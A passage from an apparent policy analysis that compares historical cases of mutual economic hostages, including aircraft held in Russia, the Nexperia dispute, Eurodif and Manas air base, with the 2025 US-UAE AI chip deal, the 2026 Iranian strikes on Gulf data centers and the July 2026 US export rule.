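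In Dublin, six other lessors had claimed more than €2.5 billion and had settled nearly all of it on secret terms by March 2025, according to The Irish Times' *Final Irish cases on planes seized in Russia almost resolved, court told* (2025). The insurers have been less successful at passing on the cost. Chubb had paid AerCap $57.6 million and Fidelis had paid it $240 million. They sued to recover about $340 million and lost in May 2026, according to Corry (2026), in *Aviation insurers Chubb & Fidelis lose Russian aircraft claims case in London*. Another London trial began in the autumn. Law360's *New Russia Aircraft Trial Tests Claims Against Reinsurers* explains that it concerns policies the airlines had arranged, and that the reinsurers think Russian law prevents the lessors from claiming on them directly.

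On January 26, 2022, the chief executive of AerCap, a leasing company that stood to lose planes in Russia, told Ireland's foreign minister that sanctions on leasing would be disastrous because "Russia would never give the aircraft back and won't pay". Western governments still imposed the sanctions, because they wanted to punish the invasion of Ukraine and because private companies and their insurers would bear most of the loss.

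The sanctions also removed Russia's reason to return the planes. A threat works only if compliance makes the punishment less likely, but by March 2022 Russia had lost access to leases and parts whether or not it gave the aircraft back. One expert told the court that the aviation sanctions were unusual because they could work only if Russian companies cooperated by returning the planes. The US government would make the same mistake if it cut off a host's chips before securing the cluster.

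Leased aircraft, like hosted compute, are expensive machines that need foreign parts and approvals, and private companies own them while governments decide what happens to them. But an airliner can work for decades, and an old one carries as many passengers as a new one, whereas AI chips lose most of their commercial value within a few years. Aircraft are also easier to recover, because a pilot can fly one out of the country before a ban takes effect. AerCap recovered several planes this way in early March, including some that Russian airlines flew to Turkey and Egypt.

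Western companies have also held Russian-owned planes, but have benefited much less. The liquidators of a Russian aircraft owner's Irish arm are suing easyJet for $72 million over six Airbus jets, according to The Irish Times' *EasyJet sued for $72m by liquidators of Irish arm* (2026). They allege that the airline grounded the jets in Madrid and Cyprus in 2022 and left them without maintenance while storage charges mounted. If so, the kind of planes that were valuable to an airline whose government helped it keep flying were a burden to one that had to obey sanctions.

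### Nexperia and the car makers

Nexperia, a Dutch company owned by the Chinese company Wingtech, makes diodes, transistors and other simple chips that car makers use in huge numbers. It made most of its wafers, the silicon discs that contain unfinished chips, in Europe and sent many of them to its plant in Dongguan, in southern China, for packaging and testing. About 70% of its shipments came from that plant, the head of its Chinese arm told Yicai Global (*Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute*, 2026).

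This was an unusually even exchange of hostages. The Dutch government had legal power over the headquarters and European countries had the wafer factories, while China had the plant that turned the wafers into chips car makers could use. Neither half of the business was worth much without the other, at least until someone found a replacement.

On September 29, 2025, the United States extended its export restrictions on blacklisted companies to subsidiaries in which they owned at least half. The blacklist included Wingtech, the Chinese owner of the Dutch chipmaker Nexperia. The next day, the Dutch economy minister, who feared that Nexperia's technology and production would leave Europe, invoked a 1952 law that had never been used before to gain the power to block or reverse the company's decisions. An Amsterdam court then suspended Wingtech's founder, Zhang Xuezheng, as Nexperia's chief executive.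 China responded on October 4 by blocking exports of Nexperia's products from the company's plant in China.

Car makers began to run short of parts within weeks. Honda stopped production at a plant in Mexico and cut it in the United States and Canada. In November it estimated that the shortage would reduce its annual operating profit by about 150 billion yen ($1 billion). The missing parts often cost only a few cents each. Cutting off electricity to a data center works in a similar way, because the host gives up a small sale of electricity to stop a much larger sale of computing.

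The two governments backed down fairly quickly. After Presidents Trump and Xi met at the end of October, China began to exempt chips for civilian use from its ban, and on November 19 the Dutch minister suspended the order. The most dangerous part of the dispute lasted about seven weeks. Pressure from car makers in Germany, Japan and the United States probably helped, but so did a wider trade truce between Washington and Beijing, which makes it hard to tell how much the mutual exposure achieved on its own.

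The dispute between the companies continued. In late October Nexperia's Dutch headquarters had stopped sending wafers to Dongguan, accusing its Chinese arm of refusing to follow instructions. The Chinese arm started looking for other wafers, and by September 2026 it had resumed work at the plant, according to Yicai Global. In less than a year, the Chinese side had therefore replaced much of what the Dutch side could withhold, so the threat that helped end the first crisis would be much weaker in a second one.

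Both sides have since gone to court. Nexperia is claiming $2 billion from Wingtech and three other defendants for setting up a competing supply chain (Li, 2026, *Nexperia takes Wingtech to court over alleged rival chip supply chain*). Wingtech rejects the claim. *Nexperia Says It Seeks Damages From Wingtech, Founder in Dutch Court* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Wingtech has its own claim in the Chinese province of Guangdong, which Wingtech provisionally values at about €1 billion. Both figures are demands, so they may exaggerate the losses. Wingtech's shares, however, had lost more than 70% of their value in 2026 by mid-November (Yicai Global, 2026, *China's Wingtech Plunges as Dutch Court Imposes Fresh Curbs*).

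On November 11, 2026, the Amsterdam court ordered Wingtech to withdraw some of its claims in China or face penalties of up to €300 million. Wingtech plans to appeal and says the order has no legal effect in China, according to Global Times' *Wingtech to appeal Dutch court's provisional ruling on Nexperia dispute* (2026). The court-appointed officials overseeing Nexperia are now asking investors whether they would buy a majority or minority stake. The officials deny planning to split the company, but Wingtech says they proposed separating the Chinese operations, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026).

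Ownership has given neither side control across the border. Wingtech can't run Nexperia from China, even though it owns the company. Nexperia owns its Chinese subsidiaries but has complained that it can't get their financial data, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026). An American company that owned a data center in the Gulf might also lose control of it if local managers took orders from the host government.

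The Nexperia comparison is a less reliable guide to how quickly a host could replace what it had lost. Several companies make wafers for simple transistors, while very few can make advanced AI chips. A host without American supplies could find another model within days but would struggle to find equivalent hardware within a year. Nexperia's customers also needed its products every week, so the disruption hurt them much sooner than a halt in new chips would hurt a finished data center.

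### Iran's share of a French uranium plant

In the third case the foreign partner supplied money, and the host had almost everything else. France, Belgium, Italy, Spain and Iran were partners in Eurodif, a company that built a plant in southern France to enrich uranium for reactor fuel. In 1974 the Shah of Iran agreed to lend France's Atomic Energy Commission $1 billion for the project, which entitled Iran to buy 10% of the output. Iran paid another $180 million in 1977 for future enrichment, according to Arms Control Today's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*.

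France had the enrichment plant, the technology and Iran's money. Iran could hurt its partners by cancelling orders and withholding further payments, but it could not interfere with the plant. It did not even learn how enrichment worked, because only France had access to the technology.

Iran broke the bargain after its 1979 revolution. The new government had little interest in nuclear power, and in June it announced that it would abandon the program and stop buying enriched uranium. It had suspended payments several months earlier, according to *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a ruling by France's highest civil court, the Court of Cassation. Eurodif had built capacity for a customer that no longer wanted it, so it and a related company asked a Paris court to freeze the money that France owed Iran. The court froze a sum provisionally set at nine billion francs.

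The loan had become a hostage for Iran's orders, although nobody had designed it as one. It was close to Williamson's ideal hostage, money, and it caused the trouble he expected. An appeal court in Paris lifted the freeze in 1982 on the ground that the money belonged to a foreign state. The Court of Cassation overturned that decision in 1984 and finally upheld the freeze in 1989. French judges were deciding how long France could keep Iranian money, whether or not the French companies deserved compensation.

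By then the dispute had spread beyond nuclear fuel. In October 1986, pro-Iranian militants in Lebanon were holding eight French citizens, and their demands included repayment of the loan (Los Angeles Times, 1986). In November France agreed to pay a first instalment of $330 million. Two of the captives had been freed about a week before the announcement, and a Lebanese militant group promised to release a diplomat a few hours after it, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Militia Says It Will Free Frenchman* (1986). France denied paying a ransom, and both governments denied any connection. The timing suggests that the payment was linked to the releases, but doesn't prove it.

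France had repaid $630 million by September 1989, according to MEES's *France and Iran to Resume Financial Negotiations* (1989). The governments reached a final settlement at the end of 1991, twelve years after the break. Arms Control Today puts the total repaid to Iran at $1.6 billion, including interest, and reports that the French companies were also compensated, partly by an export insurer. If the $1.6 billion includes the earlier instalments, Iran earned about 3% a year on its loan. American prices almost tripled between 1974 and 1991, so Iran got back only about 60% of the purchasing power it had lent.

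Iran never received any fuel. By 1991 it had changed its mind and wanted the uranium, but France refused because it considered the contract to have expired in 1990. Iran kept its indirect 10% share of Eurodif, but this turned out to be worth little in a crisis. The French Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2007) confirmed that Iran had no right to the plant's technology or uranium. France was also blocking Iran's dividends at the time because of UN sanctions.

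Iranian officials have used this history to argue that Iran can't rely on foreign suppliers and must enrich uranium itself. They leave out that Iran cancelled the original deal, and they may have wanted their own enrichment plants for other reasons, but the episode still gave them a strong argument. A host that lost its American chips after a dispute could make the same case for building an AI industry with Chinese help.

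Eurodif most closely resembles an arrangement in which a country pays for part of a data center abroad in return for a share of its computing power. A Gulf fund that invested in an American cluster would be in roughly this position, since the United States would have the site, the chips and the models. The comparison works less well for Stargate UAE, where the host has the machines on its territory and could use them after a break in relations. Another difference is that a country can buy several years' worth of uranium fuel in advance, but it can't save unused computing time for later.

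### An air base in Kyrgyzstan

Military bases raise the same problem directly between governments. *Contracting States* (Cooley and Spruyt, 2009) treats an agreement to host a foreign base as an incomplete contract over sovereignty. It is incomplete because no basing agreement can settle in advance what should happen in every possible situation. Whoever gets to decide the questions left open has what economists call residual rights of control. The tenant usually has the right to use the site, while the host keeps most of these residual rights.

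That division favors the host over time. The tenant builds runways, fuel stores and housing that it can't take home, and the host can ask for better terms at each renewal. Cooley and Spruyt also see an advantage in leaving the contract incomplete, because a government that would never give up territory permanently may agree to a temporary arrangement that it can renegotiate.

The Manas air base, at Bishkek's main airport in Kyrgyzstan, shows both effects. The United States opened it in December 2001 to support the war in Afghanistan. Kyrgyzstan controlled the site, and the United States could withhold rent and aid. By 2009 the rent was $17.4 million a year, and Manas had become an important stop for troops and a base for aerial refuelling tankers.

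In February 2009 President Kurmanbek Bakiyev announced during a visit to Moscow that Kyrgyzstan would close the American base at Manas. Russia, which wanted the Americans out of Central Asia, had just offered Kyrgyzstan about $2 billion in loans and a grant of $150 million. The Kyrgyz parliament voted for closure. Four months later Bakiyev's government agreed to let the Americans stay under a new name, the Transit Center at Manas. The rent rose to $60 million a year, and the United States promised more than $100 million for airport improvements, economic development and other programs.

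The rent increase alone cost the United States about $43 million a year, or a little over $200 million during the five years it stayed. This was small next to the war in Afghanistan, which cost roughly $100 billion a year at its height. A data center operator could likewise find it cheaper to meet a host's demand than to resist. Kyrgyzstan also lost, because Russia never delivered the largest part of its package, a $1.7 billion loan for a hydroelectric dam.

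A later Kyrgyz president refused to extend the agreement, and the Americans left in June 2014. They moved much of the work to an air base in Romania. By then the war was winding down, so losing Manas did much less damage than it would have in 2009. Kyrgyzstan regained full control of the airport but lost its best-paying tenant.

A host of AI compute could copy Bakiyev's tactic by inviting an offer from China shortly before it needed new American chips. It would not have to accept the offer and might not want to. Each round of chip replacement would give the host a chance to renegotiate, as a lease renewal does, but the owner state would also have its greatest leverage then.

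Two differences make bases safer for the tenant. The Americans could fly their tankers out of Manas, and Kyrgyzstan had no use for most of what made the base valuable, whereas a compute host could run the cluster or sell its chips. The US government also paid the higher rent itself, so it had to weigh the price against the value of staying. It did not have to do this for the private companies whose planes were in Russia.

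### What the exposure achieved

Mutual exposure did not prevent any of these breaks, but it affected how they unfolded. The table compares what each holder gained and how long each dispute lasted.

| Case | What the holder kept | Use to the holder | Length of the dispute | Effect of mutual exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft in Russia | More than 500 jets | High, because most passengers were at home | More than four years, with some insurance claims still open | Raised the cost |
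| Nexperia | One half of a supply chain on each side | Low at first, higher once the Chinese arm found new wafers | About seven weeks between governments, more than a year between companies | Probably softened the first crisis |
| Eurodif | A $1 billion loan and a finished plant | High, because France could use both | Twelve years | Raised the cost and gave French companies security |
| Manas | An airfield | Low without a paying tenant | Four months in 2009, before the final departure in 2014 | Turned an expulsion into a higher rent for five years |

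The two disputes that governments eased quickly, Nexperia and the 2009 quarrel over Manas, involved something that each side needed to keep receiving. Car makers needed chips every week, and Kyrgyzstan wanted rent every year. In each dispute, both governments could restore what they had stopped and get something in return. Russia and France had less reason to hurry because they already had planes or money they could use. This fits Williamson's rule that a hostage is safer when its holder has little use for it.

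How a dispute over a cluster played out would depend partly on the age of the chips. A host with new chips could hold out for years, much as Russia did, while one that would soon need replacements would have more reason to compromise quickly. The chips' age would matter less if the host relied on American models every day and had no good substitute, because it would need the owner's cooperation even while the chips were new.

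Each of these breaks had a cause beyond the holder's wish to take the other side's property. Russia wanted to conquer Ukraine, Iran had a revolution, and the Dutch government was worried about losing technology. Kyrgyzstan came closest to ordinary holdup, but even there a rival power supplied the opportunity. The hostages had seemed large enough to meet the earlier condition for keeping a promise, but then the gain from breaking the promise suddenly rose or the value of continued dealing collapsed. A host and an owner state that calculate their stakes only from the price of chips and electricity could overlook the most likely causes of a break.

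The governments that made the decisions often had less to lose than the companies affected by them. AerCap could not stop the sanctions, and Honda had no say in what the Dutch and Chinese governments decided. Their losses could restrain a government only if it cared about them or the companies lobbied it successfully. Car makers seem to have done better at this than aircraft lessors, perhaps because a stopped production line threatens many local jobs, while insurers around the world can share the loss of a plane. An AI developer that lost a foreign cluster might get more attention than either if its models had become important to the American government.

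Courts helped to share out the losses, but they didn't return the assets. English judges could order insurers to pay for planes in Russia because the insurers were under their jurisdiction. A Dutch court can threaten Wingtech with penalties, but it is much less certain that it can change what happens in Dongguan. Insurance for clusters could work as it did for aircraft, although the sums would be harder to cover. A war-risk limit as large as AerCap's would pay for about 3% of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi.

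### The bargains that held

These four cases can't show how often mutual hostages fail, because they are well known for having gone wrong. Partnerships that survive a dispute rarely lead to lawsuits or headlines. Suppose 1,000 partnerships each faced a serious dispute, and exchanging hostages reduced the share that broke down from 20% to 5%. The hostages would have saved 150 partnerships, but anyone who studied only the 50 that still failed would conclude that hostages never work.

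Even the arrangements that failed had worked for years. After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the European Union imposed sanctions but did not ban aircraft leasing until 2022, and Western lessors kept doing business in Russia in the meantime. The base at Manas lasted more than twelve years. Mutual exposure may have helped in both cases, although the partners also had ordinary commercial or political reasons to continue.

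Eurodif is a more useful comparison because Belgium, Italy and Spain held stakes in the same plant as Iran. They depended on France much as Iran did and had no more access to the technology. Yet according to Arms Control Today, Eurodif supplied its participating partners and went on to export fuel to almost 100 reactors around the world. The main difference seems to have been each government's relationship with France. Belgium, Italy and Spain were French allies or neighbors with many other ties to protect, while revolutionary Iran had cancelled its order and become an adversary.

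Urenco, Europe's other multinational enrichment company, treats its partners more equally than Eurodif did. It operates under an agreement between Germany, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, whereas French law alone governed Eurodif. Urenco's partners were friendly from the start, so its survival doesn't prove that the agreement is why it lasted. To find out how much hostages contribute, researchers would need to compare similar partnerships with and without them, including those that got no news coverage. The expropriation figures for 1960 to 1976 do include businesses that weren't expropriated, but they cover ordinary foreign businesses, few of which depended on supplies that another government could cut off.

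## What did the US-UAE chip deal exchange, and how did it fare in the 2026 war?

In May 2025 the United States agreed to let large numbers of advanced AI chips into the UAE. In return, the UAE agreed to invest in American data centers and to stop American technology from leaking to other countries, above all China. The deal has survived so far, unlike the aircraft leases in Russia or Iran's stake in Eurodif. But within ten months of the announcement, a third country was firing missiles at data centers in the Gulf.

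### What each government promised

The deal centers on a five-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, whose first phase is Stargate UAE. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce, G42 will build the campus and run it with several American companies. Only large American cloud companies and other approved providers may use its computing power. They could sell it to the nearly half of the world's population that lives within 3,200 kilometers of the campus.

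The number of chips comes from press reports. NDTV's *Trump Team Approves Nvidia Chip Sales For US Projects In UAE* (2025), a republished Bloomberg article, put the planned approvals at up to 500,000 advanced chips a year, with a fifth for G42. That fifth alone would equal the roughly 100,000 chips a year that American officials had at one point planned to approve in total. About 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips fill a 100-megawatt data center, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). At that density, 500,000 chips a year would fill the whole campus in about three and a half years.

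Accounts differ on what the UAE promised in return. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025) lists an Emirati commitment to "invest in, build, or finance" American data centers at least as large and powerful as those in the UAE. NDTV instead reported that the UAE would invest a dollar in the United States for every dollar of chips it receives.

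These could be very different obligations. The White House's wording covers the size of the American data centers but not of the UAE's stake in them. Read literally, it would let the UAE meet its obligation with a 5% share of a five-gigawatt campus in Texas. At Stargate UAE's projected cost per gigawatt, that campus would cost about $190 billion and the share $9.5 billion. Under a dollar-for-dollar match, filling five gigawatts in Abu Dhabi would oblige the UAE to invest about $150 billion, because computing equipment makes up roughly 80% of a campus's cost. The fact sheet mentions no penalty for investing too little.

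Both versions rest on a broader Emirati pledge to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States over ten years. By October 2025, the UAE had not broken this sum down by project.

The publicly known promises about China are also vague. The Straits Times reported that the UAE had agreed to cut its AI ties with China, but the fact sheet mentions only closer alignment with American security rules and protection against diversion. *Statement by Ambassador Yousef Al Otaiba on the U.S.-UAE AI Acceleration Partnership* (Al Otaiba, 2025) described a "Regulated Technology Environment" for Emirati buyers, with regular audits and oversight by both governments. Some American officials still thought the security conditions lacked detail.

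They had some reason to worry. Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals* pointed out that TAMM, an Emirati government platform, relied on the Chinese company Tencent for cloud services. G42 gave up its investments in Chinese companies in 2024, but control of them passed to a fund under the same national security adviser.

The UAE had few alternatives to American chips when it made the deal. In July 2025 the Chinese company Huawei was reportedly offering Gulf customers a few thousand older chips and remote access to better ones in China. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, treated Huawei's interest as a reason to sell quickly. Other officials saw the small offer as a sign that Huawei could not compete, which would have allowed Washington to ask for more.

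### What had arrived by late 2026

The Commerce Department took almost five months to issue the first export licences. In October 2025, according to NDTV, it approved several billion dollars' worth of Nvidia chips for Oracle and other American companies working in the UAE, but none for G42. An American official said the approvals followed concrete Emirati plans for a matching investment, and that further licences would depend partly on how those plans progressed. Both governments were in effect taking the small, conditional steps that Schelling recommended.

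On November 19, 2025, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* announced approval for G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Blackwell chips, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements". Soliman (2026), in *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE, Saudi Arabia*, calls the sale a core part of the administration's "Compute Diplomacy". The approved amount was about a third of the 100,000 chips G42 had hoped to receive each year. By July 2026, only a "first batch" of unknown size had arrived, according to Just Security.

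State-backed companies continued construction during the war and took measures to protect workers at the height of the fighting, according to people familiar with the project cited in Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026). On November 17, a press release carried by IT Business Net's *Abu Dhabi’s 1 GW AI Campus Needs More Power Than the Country* (2026) still described the first 200 megawatts as due in 2026, but Epoch AI listed no running capacity that month.

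| Promise in 2025 | Position by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Five gigawatts on one campus | First gigawatt under construction, with nothing running in November; later phases will probably go to several sites |
| Up to 400,000 chips a year for American companies | Several billion dollars' worth licensed in October 2025; eight named companies have needed no licence since July 2026 |
| Up to 100,000 chips a year for G42 | Up to 35,000 licensed in November 2025; no licence or cap from July 2026 to April 2027 |
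| Emirati investment in equally large American data centers | Concrete plans by October 2025, of undisclosed value |

### Do Emirati assets in the United States balance the clusters?

Emirati investments in the United States give Washington leverage beyond the supply of chips and models. Washington could freeze those investments in a dispute, much as French courts froze the money that France owed Iran.

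Official estimates of these investments differ enormously. The fact sheet puts Emirati foreign direct investment in the United States, meaning stakes large enough to give the investor some influence over a business, at $35 billion in 2023. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, the Commerce Department's July 2026 export rule in the Federal Register, gives a figure of over $1 trillion. Three years of new investment probably does not explain the difference. The higher figure may include ordinary shareholdings or pledges, and pledged investments cannot serve as a hostage until the UAE makes them.

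Even the lower figure is much larger than what American companies have at risk at Stargate UAE today. At the projected cost, the first 200 megawatts would be worth about $7.6 billion, and G42 may own some of that. If the UAE completed all five gigawatts and American companies owned four-fifths of the computing equipment, they would have about $120 billion at stake. Emirati investment in the United States would have to grow quickly to keep up, which is one purpose the matching term could serve.

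A dollar of Emirati state money in the United States probably restrains Abu Dhabi more than a dollar of Oracle's equipment in the UAE restrains Washington. Emirati state funds make many of the investments, so a freeze would hurt the government directly. Private companies would bear most of the American losses, and governments have often been willing to accept such losses, as they were when lessors lost aircraft in Russia.

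Emirati investments therefore make the host's promise more believable but don't strengthen the American one. They may weaken it, because the United States would benefit from freezing the money or seizing a data center. Under the stability condition, the owner state is already the less reliable partner when local firms own the chips, and Emirati assets in America make that imbalance worse.

Some investments are less tempting to seize because the host government also has a stake in them. GlobalFoundries, an American chip maker with Emirati backing, will run two chip plants under a $21 billion US-Japan deal (Fitzgerald, 2026, *UAE-backed GlobalFoundries to run two chip plants under $21bn US-Japan deal*). The US government is taking a further 4% stake in the company. It could freeze the Emirati shares without closing the factories, but as a shareholder it would lose money if a dispute damaged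 the business.

The UAE is also spreading its investments. Just Security notes that MGX recently increased its commitment to a Paris data center anchored by the French AI developer Mistral, and interprets this as a way to keep options outside the American and Chinese industries. Such investments also leave less of the UAE's money within Washington's reach.

### Iran attacks the data centers

American and Israeli airstrikes on February 28, 2026 began the war with Iran. Iran responded by attacking Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, Iranian drones and missiles damaged two Amazon data centers in the UAE and one in Bahrain. Amazon's cloud services in the region were still disrupted in September, according to The Straits Times.

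Stargate UAE became an explicit target in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video with a map that purportedly showed its location. Two people familiar with the project confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. In July, after a ceasefire collapsed, Iranian missiles hit Amazon's data centers in Bahrain again.

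Six people familiar with the plans told Reuters in September that the UAE was redesigning the campus in response, and four expected a network of data centers across the country instead of a single 26-square-kilometer site. The first gigawatt would stay where it was, with some extra protection. Officials were considering underground buildings, mountain sites for military and other sensitive data, blast-resistant concrete and air defenses. G42 maintained that work was going as planned.

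Spreading out the clusters would reduce what Iran could destroy in one attack, which addresses the danger of accidental loss in Raub's model. It would do little to protect an American operator from the UAE, because every site would still depend on the same government for permits and electricity. Underground halls would also raise the share of spending that nobody could recover by leaving. If the operator paid for them, it would be more exposed to holdup, whereas if the UAE paid, it would have more to lose from a halt in chip shipments.

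### What the war does to the cost

In the model by Phillips-Robins and colleagues, the UAE's prewar advantage over the United States was only about $350 million for a 100-megawatt data center. A Just Security article that shares two authors with that study estimates how the war might affect this advantage. It assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs excluding computing equipment, and annual war insurance costs of 0.5% of capital spending. Under these fairly cautious assumptions, a data center in the UAE is likely to earn less than one in the United States.

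The table roughly adds up the costs for 100 megawatts. It combines the earlier model's figures with Stargate UAE's projected cost, and spreads the insurance over twelve years with future payments discounted at 6%. The column for a longer war doubles each assumption.

| Cost | Shorter war | Longer war |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | $275 million (six months) | $550 million (one year) |
| Dearer construction | $76 million (10%) | $152 million (20%) |
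| War insurance | $160 million (0.5% a year) | $320 million (1% a year) |
| Total | About $510 million | About $1 billion |
| UAE's value compared with a US data center | $160 million lower | $670 million lower |

The delay matters most, but it is temporary. If peace returned and construction went back to its old pace and price, insurance alone would cancel the UAE's advantage only if it cost about 1.1% of capital spending a year.

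Insurance at 0.5% looks cheap after what happened to Amazon. At that price, an insurer would break even only if it expected to pay out an average of 0.5% of the site's value a year. The policy might also cover broken machines but not lost sales, which could exceed $1 billion if a 100-megawatt data center shut down for six months.

The war may also drive away the people who run the machines. Just Security cites a workforce report that found only about 15% of the UAE's AI specialists studied in the country, compared with more than half in Saudi Arabia and nearly 70% in the United States. Foreign engineers can leave easily if they feel unsafe. Their departure would hurt the operator and also make it harder for the UAE to run a seized cluster.

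### When a third country can destroy the hostage

Mutual exposure restrains only governments that would lose something by breaking the bargain. Iran had no share in the Gulf's clusters and received no American chips, so neither Washington nor Abu Dhabi could deter it by threatening to end the deal. Iran could also put pressure on both partners by attacking their assets. Just Security describes the Iranian attacks on Gulf states as an attempt to push the United States towards a ceasefire.

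The risk of outside attack also makes the owner state less trustworthy and the host more so, provided the host still values American supplies as much as before. In the earlier example, the owner stayed loyal while its cluster was worth at least 5. If a cluster worth 10 had a 30% chance of destruction whatever the partners did, its expected value would be only 7, and if the chance exceeded 50%, the owner would have reason to cut off the host. The host would gain less from seizing a cluster that a missile might soon destroy.

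It also creates a new source of disputes, because the operator depends on the host for air defense but can't easily tell whether the host has done enough. A government might protect its own ministries first, and an American company whose data center burned down could regard that as a broken promise. The host could reply that American ownership had attracted the missile.

One optimistic theory is that such sites protect the host by acting as a tripwire. The American troops in West Berlin during the Cold War were too few to stop a Soviet attack, but their deaths would have made it very hard for the United States to stay out of the war. The loss of expensive American clusters might similarly draw the United States into defending a Gulf state. Just Security cites past speculation that Gulf governments had invested in American AI partly to keep Washington committed to their security once oil mattered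 less.

The attacks are evidence against that theory. If American data centers were a tripwire, Iran should have avoided them, but they were among its first targets, and it attacked those in Bahrain again after the ceasefire failed. The US connection may even have made them more attractive targets, since Iranian state media alleged military work at the Bahrain site.

The war is an imperfect test of the tripwire idea, though. A tripwire deters an attacker who wants to keep the United States out of a war, but the United States was already bombing Iran, so Tehran had less reason to spare an Amazon building. A proper test would require an attacker that was still at peace with the United States.

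Even then, servers would probably make a weaker tripwire than soldiers. An attack on an almost empty building may kill nobody, insurers can pay to replace the equipment, and the company can move its customers elsewhere. The American government would feel more pressure to respond if the site ran military systems or trained a leading model. The UAE plans to store sensitive data inside mountains, which suggests it does not expect American ownership alone to prevent missile attacks.

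Washington did reward the UAE for its support during the war, but with better access to technology.

### Who can buy chips under the July 2026 rule

On July 10, 2026, the Commerce Department moved the UAE out of two restricted export groups and into Country Group A:5, which contains many of America's closest allies. Under the text in the Federal Register, buyers in the UAE still need a licence for AI chips unless they are on a special list. Membership in A:5 would normally have exempted every buyer, because the department enforces its worldwide licence requirement only for certain countries and companies.

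| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips without a licence | Other sensitive goods without a licence | End date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | Yes | Yes, under conditions | None |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | Yes | Yes, under conditions | None |
| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | Yes | No | April 6, 2027 |
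| MGX | No, but the department intends to review applications favorably | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones and government contractors | No, unless the department adds them to the list | No, unless the department adds them to the list | Not applicable |

The other goods include military equipment, commercial satellites and technology for nuclear power. A shipment of chips can be exempt only if the final recipient and all the end users are on the list. Separate rules against dangerous uses and users still apply. A company can apply to join the list through the Commerce Department, which must decide within 30 days after consulting the secretary of state and the president's national security adviser.

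Just Security describes the result as "near-unfettered access" for the Emirati government and G42, and argues that state-backed companies like G42 can now buy millions of chips. The rule indeed sets no cap on quantity, but the exemption covers only two Emirati companies, which is why Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) emphasizes in its title that chip access is limited to approved entities. The exemption for Emirati ministries and armed forces is arguably the bigger concession, since it has no expiry date.

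The rule gives the deadline for G42 and Core42 twice, in slightly different terms. In the introduction, the department says the two companies must become American by April 6, 2027, or apply again to keep their approval. In the legal text, their approval expires automatically on that date unless the department gives notice otherwise, and their nationality is not mentioned. The safest reading is that becoming American would not be enough unless the department also gave notice.

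The rule does not define an American company either. Emirati officials have reportedly promised that American investors will own most of G42. Eastmoney's *阿布扎比G42据悉考虑引入美国控股股东 以确保获得先进AI芯片* (2026) reports that in September 2026 G42 was in early talks about an American majority shareholder and was also considering a new company in the United States, but had made no final decision. In early December, G42 had four months left.

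### Did the rule give American leverage away?

The Commerce Department says the rule recognizes the UAE as a trusted partner. It cites decades of cooperation against Iran, the UAE's "key role" in the 2026 war, and Emirati trade with and investment in the United States. It also describes the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive exports and notes that an American export control officer works in the country. The department expects that sending the chips to the UAE will not slow data center construction in the United States.

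Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who served in both the Trump and Biden administrations, disagrees on almost every point. Eastland and King quote him in *US eases export curbs on UAE, opening door for AI chip sales* warning that the rule will give China a "backdoor" to American technology and worsen the US chip shortage. The council's analysts had already warned of smuggling and remote Chinese access in *Trump’s AI Gamble in the Gulf Reshapes U.S. Tech Strategy* (2025), where they also recognized the opposing argument that denying chips to the Gulf could push it towards Chinese suppliers.

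Just Security adds that the UAE offered no visible new concessions on security, China or Russia. It expects the change to make remote Chinese access easier, because American limits on that access were conditions of export licences that G42 no longer needs. It also notes that, before G42 received its first chip approval under President Trump, the UAE's national security adviser paid about $500 million for part of a cryptocurrency business that Trump's family had started with the family of his envoy, Steve Witkoff. The timing doesn't prove a connection, but it could make the rule easier for a later administration to attack.

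Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, called some of the criticism "inaccurate" and argued that the new status would strengthen AI security (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). His company benefits directly from the rule, as does the chip maker Cerebras, whose chief executive praised the rule as a good way to keep allies using American technology.

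The most important change for leverage may be that G42 can now receive chips unless officials act to stop it. Under the old system, officials could block chips by not answering an application, and they used this power to press the UAE on its investment pledges before approving sales. The Commerce Department expects only about 50 fewer licence applications a year, but a single approval can cover tens of thousands of chips.

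The April deadline reverses this for G42 and Core42, because their exemption will then lapse by default. The timing also helps Washington, because most of the first gigawatt will probably still need chips in April 2027. On Epoch AI's schedule, that gigawatt will not be complete until about January 2028. G42 could stockpile some chips before the deadline, but they would earn nothing without electricity and would soon become outdated.

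The deadline is a much weaker threat to the UAE as a whole. If G42 lost its approval, Oracle and OpenAI could still bring in as many chips as they could buy, and so could the Emirati armed forces. Washington would have more leverage over who owns the chips in Abu Dhabi than over whether the campus gets them. It would have to change the rule to threaten the campus itself.

Withdrawing the exemption would be fairly easy legally. The July rule took effect before its formal publication and without a public consultation, because export control law excuses such rules from the usual procedure, and the department could presumably withdraw the exemption just as quickly. But this would be more conspicuous than leaving an application unanswered, and American companies with billions of dollars invested in the UAE would object. So Washington can still cut off chips in a serious dispute, but it has given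 up much of its ability to apply quiet pressure in minor ones.

The critics give little weight to one benefit of that loss. Months of unexplained delay had frustrated Emirati officials, and the new rule gives them more assurance that American chips will keep arriving. But assurance works best when it is clear which behavior earns it. A published list of conditions, with an exemption that continued as long as the UAE met them, would have given Abu Dhabi reason both to trust Washington and to keep its distance from China.

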